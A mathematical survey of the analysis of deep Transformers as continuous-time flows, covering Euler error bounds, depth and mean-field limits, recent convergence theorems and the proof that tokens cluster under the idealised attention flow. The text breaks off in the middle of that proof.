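# Deep Transformers as continuous flows: what the analysis of residual attention layers can and cannot show

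## Treating the layers of a Transformer as time

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use it. The network turns each element of the sequence, called a token, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to every vector and adds it to that vector. The original model had six layers on the input side and six on the output side. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (Castin, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 10 to 100 layers.

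Because each layer adds to what it received, one can picture the vectors as points that move a little at every layer, with the layer number as the time. Since about 2019, researchers have also replaced the stack of layers with a differential equation, in which time is continuous. Differential equations come with well-developed tools for working out where moving points end up and how fast, which a stack of sixty layers with sixty different sets of weights lacks. A theorem obtained this way is about the equation, and it applies to the stack only to the extent that the equation approximates the stack.

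### What one layer computes

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the token vectors, each with $d$ entries. A layer has two parts. The part that lets tokens exchange information is attention, which uses three matrices learned in training. The query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ produce a score for each pair of tokens, and the value matrix $V$ determines what a token passes on. The output for token $i$ is

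$$\mathrm{Att}(x)_i=\sum_{j=1}^n w_{ij}\,Vx_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,Kx_k\rangle}}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for vectors of a given length is largest when they point the same way. The formula for $w_{ij}$ is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so each token receives a weighted average. A larger inverse temperature $\beta$ concentrates the average more on the tokens with the highest scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\beta=1$, but 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at $\beta=3$.

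Real layers run several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices; the original model had eight. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it.

The second part is the feed-forward block, a small network that acts on each token separately: $\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_2\max(0,W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. It uses the same matrices for every token but different ones in each layer. Both parts are combined with normalization, which rescales vectors to keep their entries from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, while the GPT and LLaMA families normalize the input to each part.

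Put together, a layer performs the residual update

$$x(k+1)=x(k)+F_k(x(k)),$$

where $F_k$ stands for everything layer $k$ computes. This structure has lasted. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds the models of 2024 and 2025 surprisingly close in structure to GPT-2 from 2019, with changes mostly inside the parts. Some recent models do alter the addition itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network that widens the stream of vectors running between layers and mixes the result with a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1. For such a model the plain sum above is already an idealisation.

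### The residual update as an Euler step

A differential equation $dx/dt=f(x,t)$ gives the velocity of a point at each place and time. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one on a computer, picks a small step size $\gamma$ and repeats

$$x(t+\gamma)=x(t)+\gamma f(x(t),t).$$

After $L$ steps of size $\gamma$, Euler's method has covered a time $T=\gamma L$, called the horizon. The residual update is an Euler step with $\gamma=1$ and velocity $F_k$.

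The observation came from residual networks, image classifiers that apply the same additive update to one vector at a time. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) credited it to work from 2017 and considered the limit of more layers and smaller steps, where a neural network supplies the velocity $f$ and a standard solver computes the output. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their continuous model reached a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters. This shows that a network built as a differential equation can work, but not that a network built from ordinary layers behaves like one.

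How closely Euler steps follow a continuous flow depends on the step size. For example, the exact solution of $dx/dt=-3x$ with $x(0)=1$ decays towards zero and equals 0.050 at time 1. A hundred Euler steps of size 0.01 give 0.048, but steps of size 1 give −2, 4, −8 and so on, alternating in sign and growing without bound. So the shared formula does not show that a network with step size 1 behaves like a continuous flow. That depends on how much the velocity changes during one step.

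Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to Transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*. They faced a new difficulty because tokens do not move independently, so they borrowed the physics of interacting particles, and this literature has used "particle" as a synonym for token ever since. In their equation, the velocity of a token is the sum of an attention term, which depends on all the tokens, and a feed-forward term, which depends on that token alone. A Transformer layer applies the attention term and then the feed-forward term, which numerical analysts call a splitting scheme.

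They stated the correspondence as a formal claim, but it holds by definition. They defined the velocity as the layer's output divided by $\gamma$, so multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the output back whatever $\gamma$ is. By that definition, every residual network, whatever its depth and weights, is an Euler solver for some equation. The equation may not help us understand the network, because the layers fix the velocity at only $L$ moments and it can change sharply from one to the next. The claim becomes informative once someone shows that the updates are small, or that neighbouring layers compute similar things.

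Two further papers shaped later work. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, described self-attention as a system of interacting particles that runs for a finite number of steps, one per layer, so their description does not require a limit of infinitely many layers. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, did take that limit, after removing the feed-forward blocks and using the same matrices in every layer (tied weights). They justified it by pointing to the 96 layers of GPT-3. This justification is weak, because 96 layers with step size 1 give a long time horizon, $T=96$, without making the steps smaller. The steps become small only if each layer's contribution shrinks as the number of layers grows.

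### The attention flow and what it omits

Most of the theorems about tokens in continuous time concern one simplified equation, from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. They started from normalization. A common version divides each vector by its length and multiplies the result by a trained diagonal matrix. If that matrix is the identity, every token lies on the unit sphere. As support they cited ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model in which the entries of the diagonal matrix average 0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so that the matrix merely rescales the sphere. They then set $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to the identity as well, which gives the attention flow:

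$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\right),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{k=1}^n e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}.$$

The expression in parentheses is the softmax average of all the tokens. The projection $P_x y=y-\langle x,y\rangle x$ removes the part of that average that points along $x$, and what remains moves the token along the sphere. Each token moves towards the others, most strongly towards those it already resembles. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) sets out the best-known consequence, which is that in three or more dimensions almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point.

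The equation omits a good deal:

- It has no feed-forward blocks. Geshkovski and colleagues themselves call these critically important in applications, and they hold a large share of a model's parameters. A feed-forward block can push apart tokens that attention has drawn together.
- It has one head. With several heads, each with its own matrices, a token responds to several different averages at once.
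- It has no causal mask, so every token influences every other. In a text generator the first token draws on itself alone, and influence runs in one direction only. Rigollet reports closely related behaviour under masking, but his own analysis leaves the mask out.
- Its weights are the same at all times. ALBERT does tie its weights, which is why it keeps turning up in this literature, and the derivation in *SympFormer* (2026) makes the same assumption. Most Transformers learn new matrices for each layer. Castin and colleagues let the matrices vary with time, as does the model in *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025). The identity is also a special choice among constant weights: with $V$ equal to minus the identity, the tokens repel one another.
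- Its steps are infinitely small, where a standard network has a step size of 1. Take two tokens at right angles, identity matrices and $\beta$ near zero. One layer of step size 1, followed by normalization, cuts the angle between them from 90 to about 53 degrees.

Geshkovski and colleagues remark that all their results also hold in discrete time, by the same techniques. That would answer the last objection for their simplified model, but not the other four.

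### Four limits

"The limit of a deep Transformer" can mean several things, because researchers send four different quantities to infinity, often more than one in the same paper.

As the number of layers $L$ grows with the horizon $T$ fixed, the step size $T/L$ shrinks, and a deep enough network approximates a differential equation up to time $T$. The type of equation depends on the scaling. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, recall that a step size of $1/L$ leads to an ordinary differential equation and $1/\sqrt L$ to a stochastic one, in which noise persists. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, keep the step size $\eta$ explicit and find that the number of heads also matters, because averaging over heads reduces the noise. Their error bound grows exponentially with the horizon $\eta L$. They also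 assume that weights are drawn independently for each layer, which is strictly true only before training.

Letting the horizon $T$ go to infinity is different from adding layers to a network, because it takes the equation as given and lets time run forever. This limit shows where the tokens finally settle, but not how long they take. DeepSeek V3 repeats its block 61 times, so at step size 1 its horizon is 61, and an event that the equation reaches at time 10,000 has no bearing on it. We also can't simply combine this limit with the previous one, because an error bound that grows exponentially with $T$ guarantees nothing as $T$ goes to infinity.

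We can also let the number of tokens grow without bound. In this mean-field limit, only the distribution of tokens matters, and it evolves according to a partial differential equation called the continuity equation. Results in this limit describe the overall spread of tokens in a very long input, and we can infer little from them about a particular word in a short prompt. The standard error estimate is also poor in high dimension. For tokens drawn at random on the sphere, Geshkovski and colleagues give an initial error that shrinks like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. ALBERT's vectors have 4,096 entries, and at that dimension the factor is 1 for a single token and still 0.998 for 1,024 tokens. Other ways of measuring the error avoid this problem in some cases, so the limit may be a better approximation than the estimate suggests, but the estimate alone does not show that the approximation is accurate at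 realistic sizes.

Finally, one can let the number of heads go to infinity, so that a layer becomes an average over a distribution of attention parameters. Researchers mostly use this limit to study training. Barboni and colleagues combine it with infinite depth and show that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough. The limit also depends on how the model is scaled. According to *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024), all heads behave the same way when the dimension of the keys and queries goes to infinity, but they remain different from one another when the number of heads goes to infinity at a fixed dimension. Both of these limits are taken at a fixed number of training steps.

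### Kinds of evidence

Theorems about limits are only part of the evidence about a real network with a few dozen layers. Other theorems and experiments do not take a limit, and each kind of work addresses a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorems | Does a stack of layers approach a continuous flow as its steps shrink, and how fast? | The error bound of Koubbi and colleagues for random layers |
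| Theorems about the idealised flow | Where do tokens go under a given equation? | The single-cluster theorem in Rigollet's survey |
| Theorems about finite layers | What does a layer do to its tokens at its actual step size? | Bounds by Vuckovic and colleagues on how far attention can stretch distances |
| Approximation theorems | Do weights exist that bring a network within a stated error of any target function in a class? | Results on maps from token distributions to output tokens, which Barboni and colleagues cite |
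| Measurements on trained networks | Does the predicted behaviour occur with the weights that training produces? | Similarities between tokens, layer by layer, in ALBERT (Geshkovski and colleagues) |
| Controlled experiments | Does changing one feature of the network have the effect that the theory predicts? | The redesigned layer of Lu and colleagues |

An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Lu and colleagues used a more accurate splitting scheme to design a layer with a feed-forward block on each side of attention, and it beat the standard Transformer on all their tasks with the same number of parameters. They cautiously describe this result as consistent "in a way" with the theory. The theory did predict a better score, but a rearranged layer could also score better for reasons unrelated to differential equations. They would need to measure the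 size of the layer updates to tell the difference.

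## Theorems on when a deep stack approaches a continuous flow

Euler steps of size 0.01 followed the decay $dx/dt=-3x$ closely, and steps of size 1 did not follow it at all. For step sizes in between, numerical analysis has a standard bound on how far Euler's method can be from the exact solution. Every theorem in this section builds on this bound. The theorems differ mainly in whether they assume the weights are fixed in advance, random, or the result of training.

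### The Euler error bound

Suppose that a stack of $L$ layers and a flow $dx/dt=f(x,t)$ start from the same vector, and that each layer takes a step of size $\gamma=T/L$ using the flow's velocity. After $k$ layers the flow has reached time $t_k=k\gamma$, and $e_k$ is the distance between the stack's vector $x_k$ and the flow's vector $x(t_k)$. The bound on $e_k$ uses two constants. The Lipschitz constant $K$ (not the key matrix) limits how much the velocity differs between two places: $|f(x,t)-f(y,t)|\le K|x-y|$. The constant $M$ is an upper limit on the acceleration of the exact solution.

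A layer uses the velocity at the start of its step, while the flow's velocity changes along the way. If the step starts exactly on the flow, then by Taylor's theorem the distance between the two at the end of the step, called the local error, is at most $M\gamma^2/2$.

From the second layer on, the stack no longer starts on the flow. It is already $e_k$ away, so it reads a velocity that is wrong by up to $Ke_k$, and the step turns this into an extra displacement of up to $\gamma Ke_k$. Together,

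$$e_{k+1}\le(1+\gamma K)\,e_k+\frac{M\gamma^2}{2}.$$

Each layer therefore enlarges the old error by a factor $1+\gamma K$ and adds a new one. Starting from $e_0=0$, the contributions form a geometric series:

$$e_L\le\frac{M\gamma^2}{2}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}(1+\gamma K)^j=\frac{M\gamma}{2K}\left((1+\gamma K)^L-1\right)\le\frac{MT}{2K}\left(e^{KT}-1\right)\frac1L.$$

The last step uses $1+\gamma K\le e^{\gamma K}$ and $\gamma L=T$. This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality, which turns a step-by-step inequality into an exponential bound. The factor $1/L$ appears because $L$ local errors, each of order $1/L^2$, add up to order $1/L$. The factor $e^{KT}$ accounts for the growth of early errors through the remaining layers.

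The equation $dx/dt=x$ with $x(0)=1$ shows both factors. Its solution is $e^t$, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and $L$ Euler steps give $(1+T/L)^L$.

| Horizon $T$ | Layers $L$ | Stack | Flow | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.613 | 2.718 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 24 | 2.664 | 2.718 | 0.055 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 24 | 93.9 | 148.4 | 54.6 | 2,279 |

At $T=1$, doubling the depth roughly halves the error, and a 24-layer stack is within 2% of the flow. At $T=5$, the error with 24 layers is 37%, and a stack would need about 610 layers to reduce it to 2%. The bound is far too pessimistic in the last row because it assumes the largest acceleration and the fastest error growth throughout the flow.

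Errors need not grow if the flow pulls neighbouring points together, but a stack does the same only when its steps are small enough. Suppose a point circles the origin at 1 radian per unit of time while its distance from the origin shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.1. The flow spirals inwards, but Euler steps larger than about 0.2 spiral outwards. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, states that once the steps are small the stack contracts at the flow's full exponential rate. The spiral is a counterexample, because small steps do contract but always more slowly than the flow.

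For attention, $K$ depends on the size of the tokens. Castin and colleagues show that if all tokens lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, a token's velocity changes with its own position at a rate of at most $\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert R^2$, where $A$ is the score matrix and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With both norms equal to 1 and $R=2$, this is 4, so $e^{KT}$ is about 55 at $T=1$ and about 485 million at $T=5$. These are upper bounds, and real errors may be much smaller, but this growth is why nearly all the theorems fix a short horizon, usually $T=1$.

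### A flow for each network, or one flow for all depths

The derivation assumed that the velocity $f$ is known at every time. A Transformer defines it only at $L$ times, one for each layer, so constructing a continuous flow requires choosing the velocity in between.

The simplest flow uses the first layer's weights for the first interval of length $\gamma$, then jumps to the second layer's weights, and so on. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, prove that a stack stays within a constant times $\gamma$ of this flow. Neighbouring layers may have completely different weights because each jump happens where a new Euler step begins. Within a step, the velocity changes only because the tokens move and because of a smooth scaling factor that Huan and Yuan allow. The proof requires a bound on the size of the velocity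 and a bound on its Lipschitz constant, with the same bounds holding for every layer and every depth. Huan and Yuan verify both for a block with one masked attention head and a feed-forward part, without normalization, as long as the tokens and weights stay in a bounded region. They state that this condition must be checked and that an unconstrained Transformer may not satisfy it.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion for residual networks with step size $1/L$. Between layers, they use a velocity that changes smoothly from one layer's function to the next, and their bound has the same form as the one above with $T=1$. But because this change happens within a time of $1/L$, the acceleration has an extra term equal to $L$ times the difference between neighbouring layers.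 If that difference does not shrink with depth, the factor $L$ cancels the $1/L$ in the bound, and the error need not vanish.

Two examples show that a deep stack does not always approach a continuous flow. In the first, layer $k$ adds $k/L$, and the network ends up 1/2 away from the flow at every depth. This example may seem unfair because the velocity is the layer number $k$, which grows without limit as the network gets deeper. In the second, the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and the velocity is the square of the weight. Every layer has velocity 1, so the network moves by a total of 1. A flow that interpolates the weights linearly passes through zero between any two layers, so its velocity averages only 1/3 and the gap is 2/3 at every depth.

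The jumping flow reproduces both examples exactly. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they compare the network with different flows, both of which agree with its weights at every layer. The choice of flow hardly matters when layers vary smoothly, but otherwise a statement such as "this network discretizes a neural ODE" has no clear meaning unless the interpolation is specified.

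Some networks do not stay close to any flow. Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network to compute $-x^2/2$ and found that its trajectories crossed, which two solutions of the same differential equation cannot do. Two numbers can swap order within one layer only if the layer's correction falls faster than its input rises. With a step size of 1/300, the unscaled correction must then have a Lipschitz constant above 300. Huan and Yuan's theorem excludes such layers by holding the Lipschitz bound $K$ fixed as the depth grows.

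Even where their theorem applies, it gives each network its own flow, and these flows can be unrelated. Suppose the velocity is $\theta x$ and every weight $\theta$ is 1 if the number of layers is even and −1 if it is odd. Starting from 1, a stack of 100 layers ends at 2.705 and a stack of 101 layers at 0.366. Each output is close to the endpoint of its own flow, 2.718 for the even stack and 0.368 for the odd one, but as the depth grows the outputs keep alternating between values near these two and never converge.

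For convergence to a single flow, Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, add a condition on the weights. Let $\theta_L(t)$ be the weights of the $L$-layer network, laid out over time with jumps, and let $\theta(t)$ be a fixed limiting path that varies smoothly. Then the distance between the network and the flow driven by $\theta$ is at most

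$$C_T\left(\gamma+\int_0^T|\theta_L(t)-\theta(t)|\,dt\right).$$

The first term is the Euler error, and the second is the total mismatch in the weights. The mismatch enters through an integral, so a few layers that differ from the limit add little to the bound. If 3 layers out of 60 are off by 1 and the rest agree with the limit, the integral is $0.05\,T$. The theorem covers a fairly realistic block, with several heads, a causal mask, a feed-forward part and normalization before each sublayer. Normalization also helps the proof because it bounds the input to every sublayer, so with bounded weights the tokens stay bounded over a finite horizon.

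The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Consecutive layers nearly cancel if the velocity is $\theta x$ and the weights alternate between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, even though these weights do not settle on any path. A stack of 100 such layers that starts from 1 ends at 0.995, and deeper stacks converge to the flow in which nothing moves. This differs from the example with squared weights because the velocity here is proportional to the weight, so averaging the weights over neighbouring layers also averages their effect.

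### When gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers alike

The theorems above take the weights as given, but in practice they come from training a separate network at each depth. Sander and colleagues give a reason why training might preserve smoothness. A layer's gradient depends on its input vector and the error signal propagated back to it. If the residual steps are small, both are nearly the same for neighbouring layers, so layers that start out alike receive nearly the same updates and remain alike.

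They prove this for linear residual layers, which multiply the vector by a matrix and have no attention or other nonlinearity. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small updates, on a squared error. If neighbouring weight matrices initially differ by at most a constant times $1/L$, the same bound holds throughout training, possibly with a larger constant. If the initial weights also approach a limiting function of depth at rate $1/L$, then throughout training the weights converge at rate $1/L$ to a limit that is Lipschitz in both depth and training time, and the network converges to the corresponding flow.

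The result also requires a very small initial loss. For inputs with identity covariance, the matrix that the untrained network computes must lie within about 0.04 of the best-fitting matrix. The theorem also requires initial weights of norm at most 1/4, which puts the network within about 0.28 of the identity. So it covers networks that start near both the identity and the best fit. It shows that gradient descent can keep layers alike. The argument about neighbouring gradients seems as if it should extend further, but the paper leaves the nonlinear case open.

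The other obstacle is initialization. Giving every layer the same initial weights satisfies the smoothness condition. But each layer's weights are usually drawn independently, so neighbouring layers differ as much as distant ones, however deep the stack is.

### Independent layers trained with AdamW

Gibson and Reisinger (2026) explain in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* why layers with independent weights have no ordinary continuous counterpart. In a flow with weights $\theta(t)$, the weights at any two times, however close, would have to be independent draws from the same distribution. No measurable random process has this property. The weights would jump at every instant, so there would be no velocity to integrate.

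A deep stack with random weights can still approach a flow, because the randomness averages out across layers. Suppose that each layer adds $\theta_k/L$, where $\theta_k$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The total displacement has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt L$, which is 0.1 for 100 layers. If each layer also averages over $H$ independent heads, the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{LH}$. The network approaches a flow whose velocity is the average over all possible draws. Individual weights have no limit, but their distribution is the same in every layer, and the flow depends only on that distribution. With a step size of $1/\sqrt L$, the standard deviation would be 1 at any depth, which is why that scaling leads to a stochastic equation.

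Gibson and Reisinger prove that a version of this holds during training as well. Their expected error is at most a constant times

$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{L^{1/3}H^{1/2}}.$$

The bound applies to the tokens and to the error signals that training sends backwards, for the worst input in a bounded region and the worst token in that input. Halving its second term requires either eight times as many layers or four times as many heads. The constant does not depend on the number of tokens, which is unusual, since a bound over all possible inputs normally gets worse as the inputs get longer.

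The setting is more restricted than the title might suggest:

- The network has attention only, without feed-forward blocks.
- There is no causal mask, so every token responds to the same distribution of tokens. Gibson and Reisinger point to image Transformers and BERT-style language models as the relevant cases, which leaves out text generators.
- There is no normalization. They say that normalizing after each layer would improve the bounds, because without it the argument allows tokens to grow exponentially.
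- The sum over heads carries a factor $1/(LH)$, and they multiply the gradients by $LH$ to compensate. Without the factor $1/L$ the steps would not shrink.
- The initial weights are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support. This is a mild assumption, since common schemes such as Xavier uniform satisfy it. Attention contains an exponential of the weights, so unbounded weights could make its sensitivity infinite on average.
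- The number of training steps is finite, and the constant depends on it.

The proof relies on AdamW, the usual optimizer for large language models, to keep the weights bounded. The gradient of softmax attention can grow like the cube of the weights, which is too fast for an ordinary penalty on squared weights to control. Gibson and Reisinger estimate that directly extending earlier arguments would give a bound that grows triply exponentially with the number of training steps. AdamW limits the size of each update by rescaling the gradient, and shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Once a weight is large enough, the shrinkage exceeds any possible update. All weights therefore stay in one bounded region throughout training, so a single Lipschitz constant holds at every step.

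Under a symmetric initialization such as Xavier uniform, each head's output matrix has mean zero and is independent of the head's other matrices, so the average velocity is zero. In the limit, the untrained network therefore does not move its tokens, and any motion in the flow comes from training.

*Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers transformers with feed-forward blocks, trained by gradient flow with a penalty on squared weights. The error for $H$ heads is of order $1/L+\sqrt{\log(L+1)/H}$, with a constant that depends on the number of tokens and on training time. More layers do not reduce the second term, so the number of heads must also grow for this rate to approach zero. For residual networks without attention, Gibson and Reisinger credit Lénaïc Chizat with a rate of $1/L+1/\sqrt{LH}$, which approaches zero as depth grows even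 if the number of heads is fixed. The table evaluates the three rates for 64 layers and 16 heads, with every constant set to 1.

| Result | Network | Rate at $L=64$, $H=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward blocks | 0.53 |
| Gibson and Reisinger | Attention only | 0.08 |
| Chizat | Residual network, no attention | 0.05 |

The true constants are unknown and may be large, so the table only compares how the rates scale. Gibson and Reisinger get a slower rate than Chizat because they want a bound that holds for all inputs at once. Their proof divides the layers into blocks, treats each token's path within a block as nearly straight, and averages over all the heads in the block. Longer blocks improve the averaging but worsen the straight-path approximation, and blocks of about $L^{2/3}$ layers balance the two. They expect that the gap can be closed.

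### Many tokens

Gibson and Reisinger's bound does not get worse with more tokens. This is separate from whether the flow for a long input approaches the mean-field limit, in which only the distribution of tokens matters.

Castin and colleagues prove that as a finite set of tokens better approximates a distribution, its flow converges to that of the distribution over any finite horizon. The result covers weights that vary with time and several kinds of attention. It follows from a bound showing that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions at time $t$ is at most a constant times their initial distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a causal mask the order of the tokens matters, so they attach a position to each token and use a distance that compares tokens at equal positions.

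The estimate is weak because its constant grows exponentially with the radius that the tokens can reach, and that radius grows exponentially with time. With $\lVert V\rVert=1$, the radius may grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ by time 5. The paper describes the estimate as very loose at large times.

In *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) follow one token, such as the last in a prompt, as it interacts with $n$ context tokens drawn independently from some population. For a general flow of this kind in dimension $d$, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, which is too slow to be useful when vectors have thousands of entries. For Transformers, it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, or about 0.03 for 1,000 tokens, before constants. This is because attention uses the context only through averages, namely the numerator and denominator of the softmax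 formula, and the average of $n$ independent samples has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension. Context tokens influence one another and stop being independent after the first layer, but they prove that the dependence stays weak enough to preserve the rate. The constant is acceptable because the horizon is 1, and a longer horizon would bring back the exponential factor from Grönwall's inequality.

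The result for training is weaker than the one for a fixed network. For Transformers, the weights learned from finite contexts differ from those learned from infinite ones by order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector and $n$ is the context length. With $d = 4{,}096$, this is small only when contexts are much longer than 4,096 tokens. The estimate also holds only for a limited number of training steps, unless a strong penalty keeps the weights small. Both results assume that the words in a prompt are independent draws from a population, which is not true of real text.

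### Step size 1 and a fixed depth

A trained Transformer has a fixed depth and step size 1, so its time horizon equals its number of layers $L$. The Euler bound then becomes $\frac{M}{2K}(e^{KL}-1)$, which grows with depth. For $dx/dt=x$ with $x(0)=1$, 24 Euler steps of size 1 give $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, while the flow reaches $e^{24}$, or about 26.5 billion.

Rewriting the same network with step size $1/L$ and a velocity $L$ times as large does not help. The horizon becomes 1, but $K$ also becomes $L$ times as large, so $KT$ stays the same. The Lipschitz constant that matters is $\gamma K$, that of the correction the layer actually adds. In the example, the output of 24 layers is 2% below the flow's when $\gamma K$ is 1/24, 11% below when it is 0.1, and too small by a factor of about 1,600 when it is 1.

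Fein-Ashley presents his convergence theorem as a result about the standard Transformer update, but he puts a factor $1/L$ in front of every layer and uses the same function in all of them. With those two changes, the textbook theorem on Euler's method applies directly. Gao and colleagues and Gibson and Reisinger also insert the factor, but they state it explicitly as part of the model. All of these theorems describe a family of networks whose corrections shrink as the depth grows, so they can apply to a single trained model only after someone specifies the other networks in its family.

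Networks can be built with the factor, and it did not reduce accuracy when Sander and colleagues trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, with and without it. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images was 95.5% in both cases. On the larger ImageNet collection, it was 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without it.

Sander and colleagues also tested whether a few dozen such layers are enough to behave like a flow. A flow can run backwards, so one can recover earlier vectors from later ones by subtracting each layer's correction, evaluated at the later vector. The error of this reconstruction is of order $1/L$ if the layers are bounded and have a common Lipschitz constant. They used the reconstructed vectors to compute gradients, which saves memory. On ImageNet, training failed when they did this in a group of 23 blocks of ResNet-101. It worked with 100 blocks per group, where they started from a network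 with tied weights within each group and improved its accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. The experiment covers only image networks and one use of the flow, but many Transformers have about 23 blocks, and the result gives reason to doubt that this is deep enough to treat them as flows.

A stack with a large Euler error can still follow a flow. The stack that doubles its value at every layer passes through 2, 4 and 8, as does the exact solution of $dx/dt=(\ln 2)\,x$ at times 1, 2 and 3. That flow's velocity is $(\ln 2)\,x$, whereas the layer's correction is $x$. The theorems about merging tokens use the attention formula itself as the velocity, so the Euler error is the error relevant to them.

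## Proofs that tokens merge in the idealised attention flow

A stack whose steps are small enough follows some continuous flow, so it matters where a flow takes its tokens. In the attention flow, the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. Mathematicians have proved for this flow that in dimension $d\ge 3$, for any $\beta\ge 0$, the $n$ tokens converge to a single point on the sphere from almost every starting arrangement.

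Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues (2024) credit the theorem to a 2018 paper by Markdahl and colleagues on how groups of agents reach consensus, and give a shorter proof in *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions*. Geshkovski and colleagues had proved it only for $\beta$ below a constant times $1/n$ or above a constant times $n^2$, and learned of the 2018 result after releasing the first version of their paper.

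"Almost every" means that the set of exceptions has zero volume, so a starting configuration drawn at random from a density is an exception with probability zero. In one exception, 2 of 100 tokens start at the north pole and the other 98 start near the south pole, 49 slightly to each side. By symmetry the two northern tokens never move, and the rest gather at the south pole.

### An energy that only rises

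The proof rests on one function of all the token positions, the interaction energy

$$E=\frac1{2\beta}\sum_{i,j}\exp\big(\beta\,\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\big),$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all $n$ tokens. It is largest when all tokens coincide. When token $i$ moves, it changes every term that contains $x_i$. Each pair occurs twice in the double sum, which cancels the factor 1/2, so the gradient of $E$ with respect to $x_i$ is the projection of $\sum_j e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j$ onto the sphere. That is the token's velocity multiplied by the softmax denominator $Z_i$. Therefore

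$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i\left|\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right|^2\ge 0.$$

The energy rises as long as any token moves, so the tokens cannot cycle back to an earlier arrangement. The factors $Z_i$ change how fast each token moves, but Criscitiello and colleagues point out that they do not change which arrangements are stationary or which of those are saddles. A proof for the simpler flow without the softmax denominator therefore covers both flows.

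Since the energy has a maximum, it must level off. That does not yet show that the tokens settle. A point could climb towards a circular ridge while going round it ever more slowly, and never approach any one place. Łojasiewicz's theorem, from 1963, excludes this for analytic functions, those that equal their own power series near every point, and $E$ is one of them. Near a stationary arrangement, let $g$ be the amount by which the energy still falls short of its limit. Łojasiewicz proved that $g\le c\,|\nabla E|^p$ for some constants $c$ and $p>1$. The speed of the flow is $|\nabla E|$ and the shortfall shrinks at the rate $|\nabla E|^2$, so

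$$\text{speed}=\frac{|\nabla E|^2}{|\nabla E|}\le\left(\frac{c}{g}\right)^{1/p}\left(-\frac{dg}{dt}\right).$$

Integrating the right-hand side gives a distance proportional to $g^{1-1/p}$, which is finite because $p>1$. Because the path has finite length, it converges to a stationary arrangement.

### Why the other stationary arrangements are saddles

Many arrangements other than a single cluster are stationary, such as two tokens at opposite poles or tokens forming a regular polygon on the equator. For each one, the proof has to show that some small movement raises the energy.

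Criscitiello and colleagues move all the tokens at once towards a common direction $u$, chosen at random. Write $t_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ for the cosine between two tokens. At a stationary arrangement, the second derivative of $E$ along this motion, added up over $d$ mutually perpendicular choices of $u$, is at least

$$\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta t_{ij}}\,(1-t_{ij})\,(d-2-t_{ij}).$$

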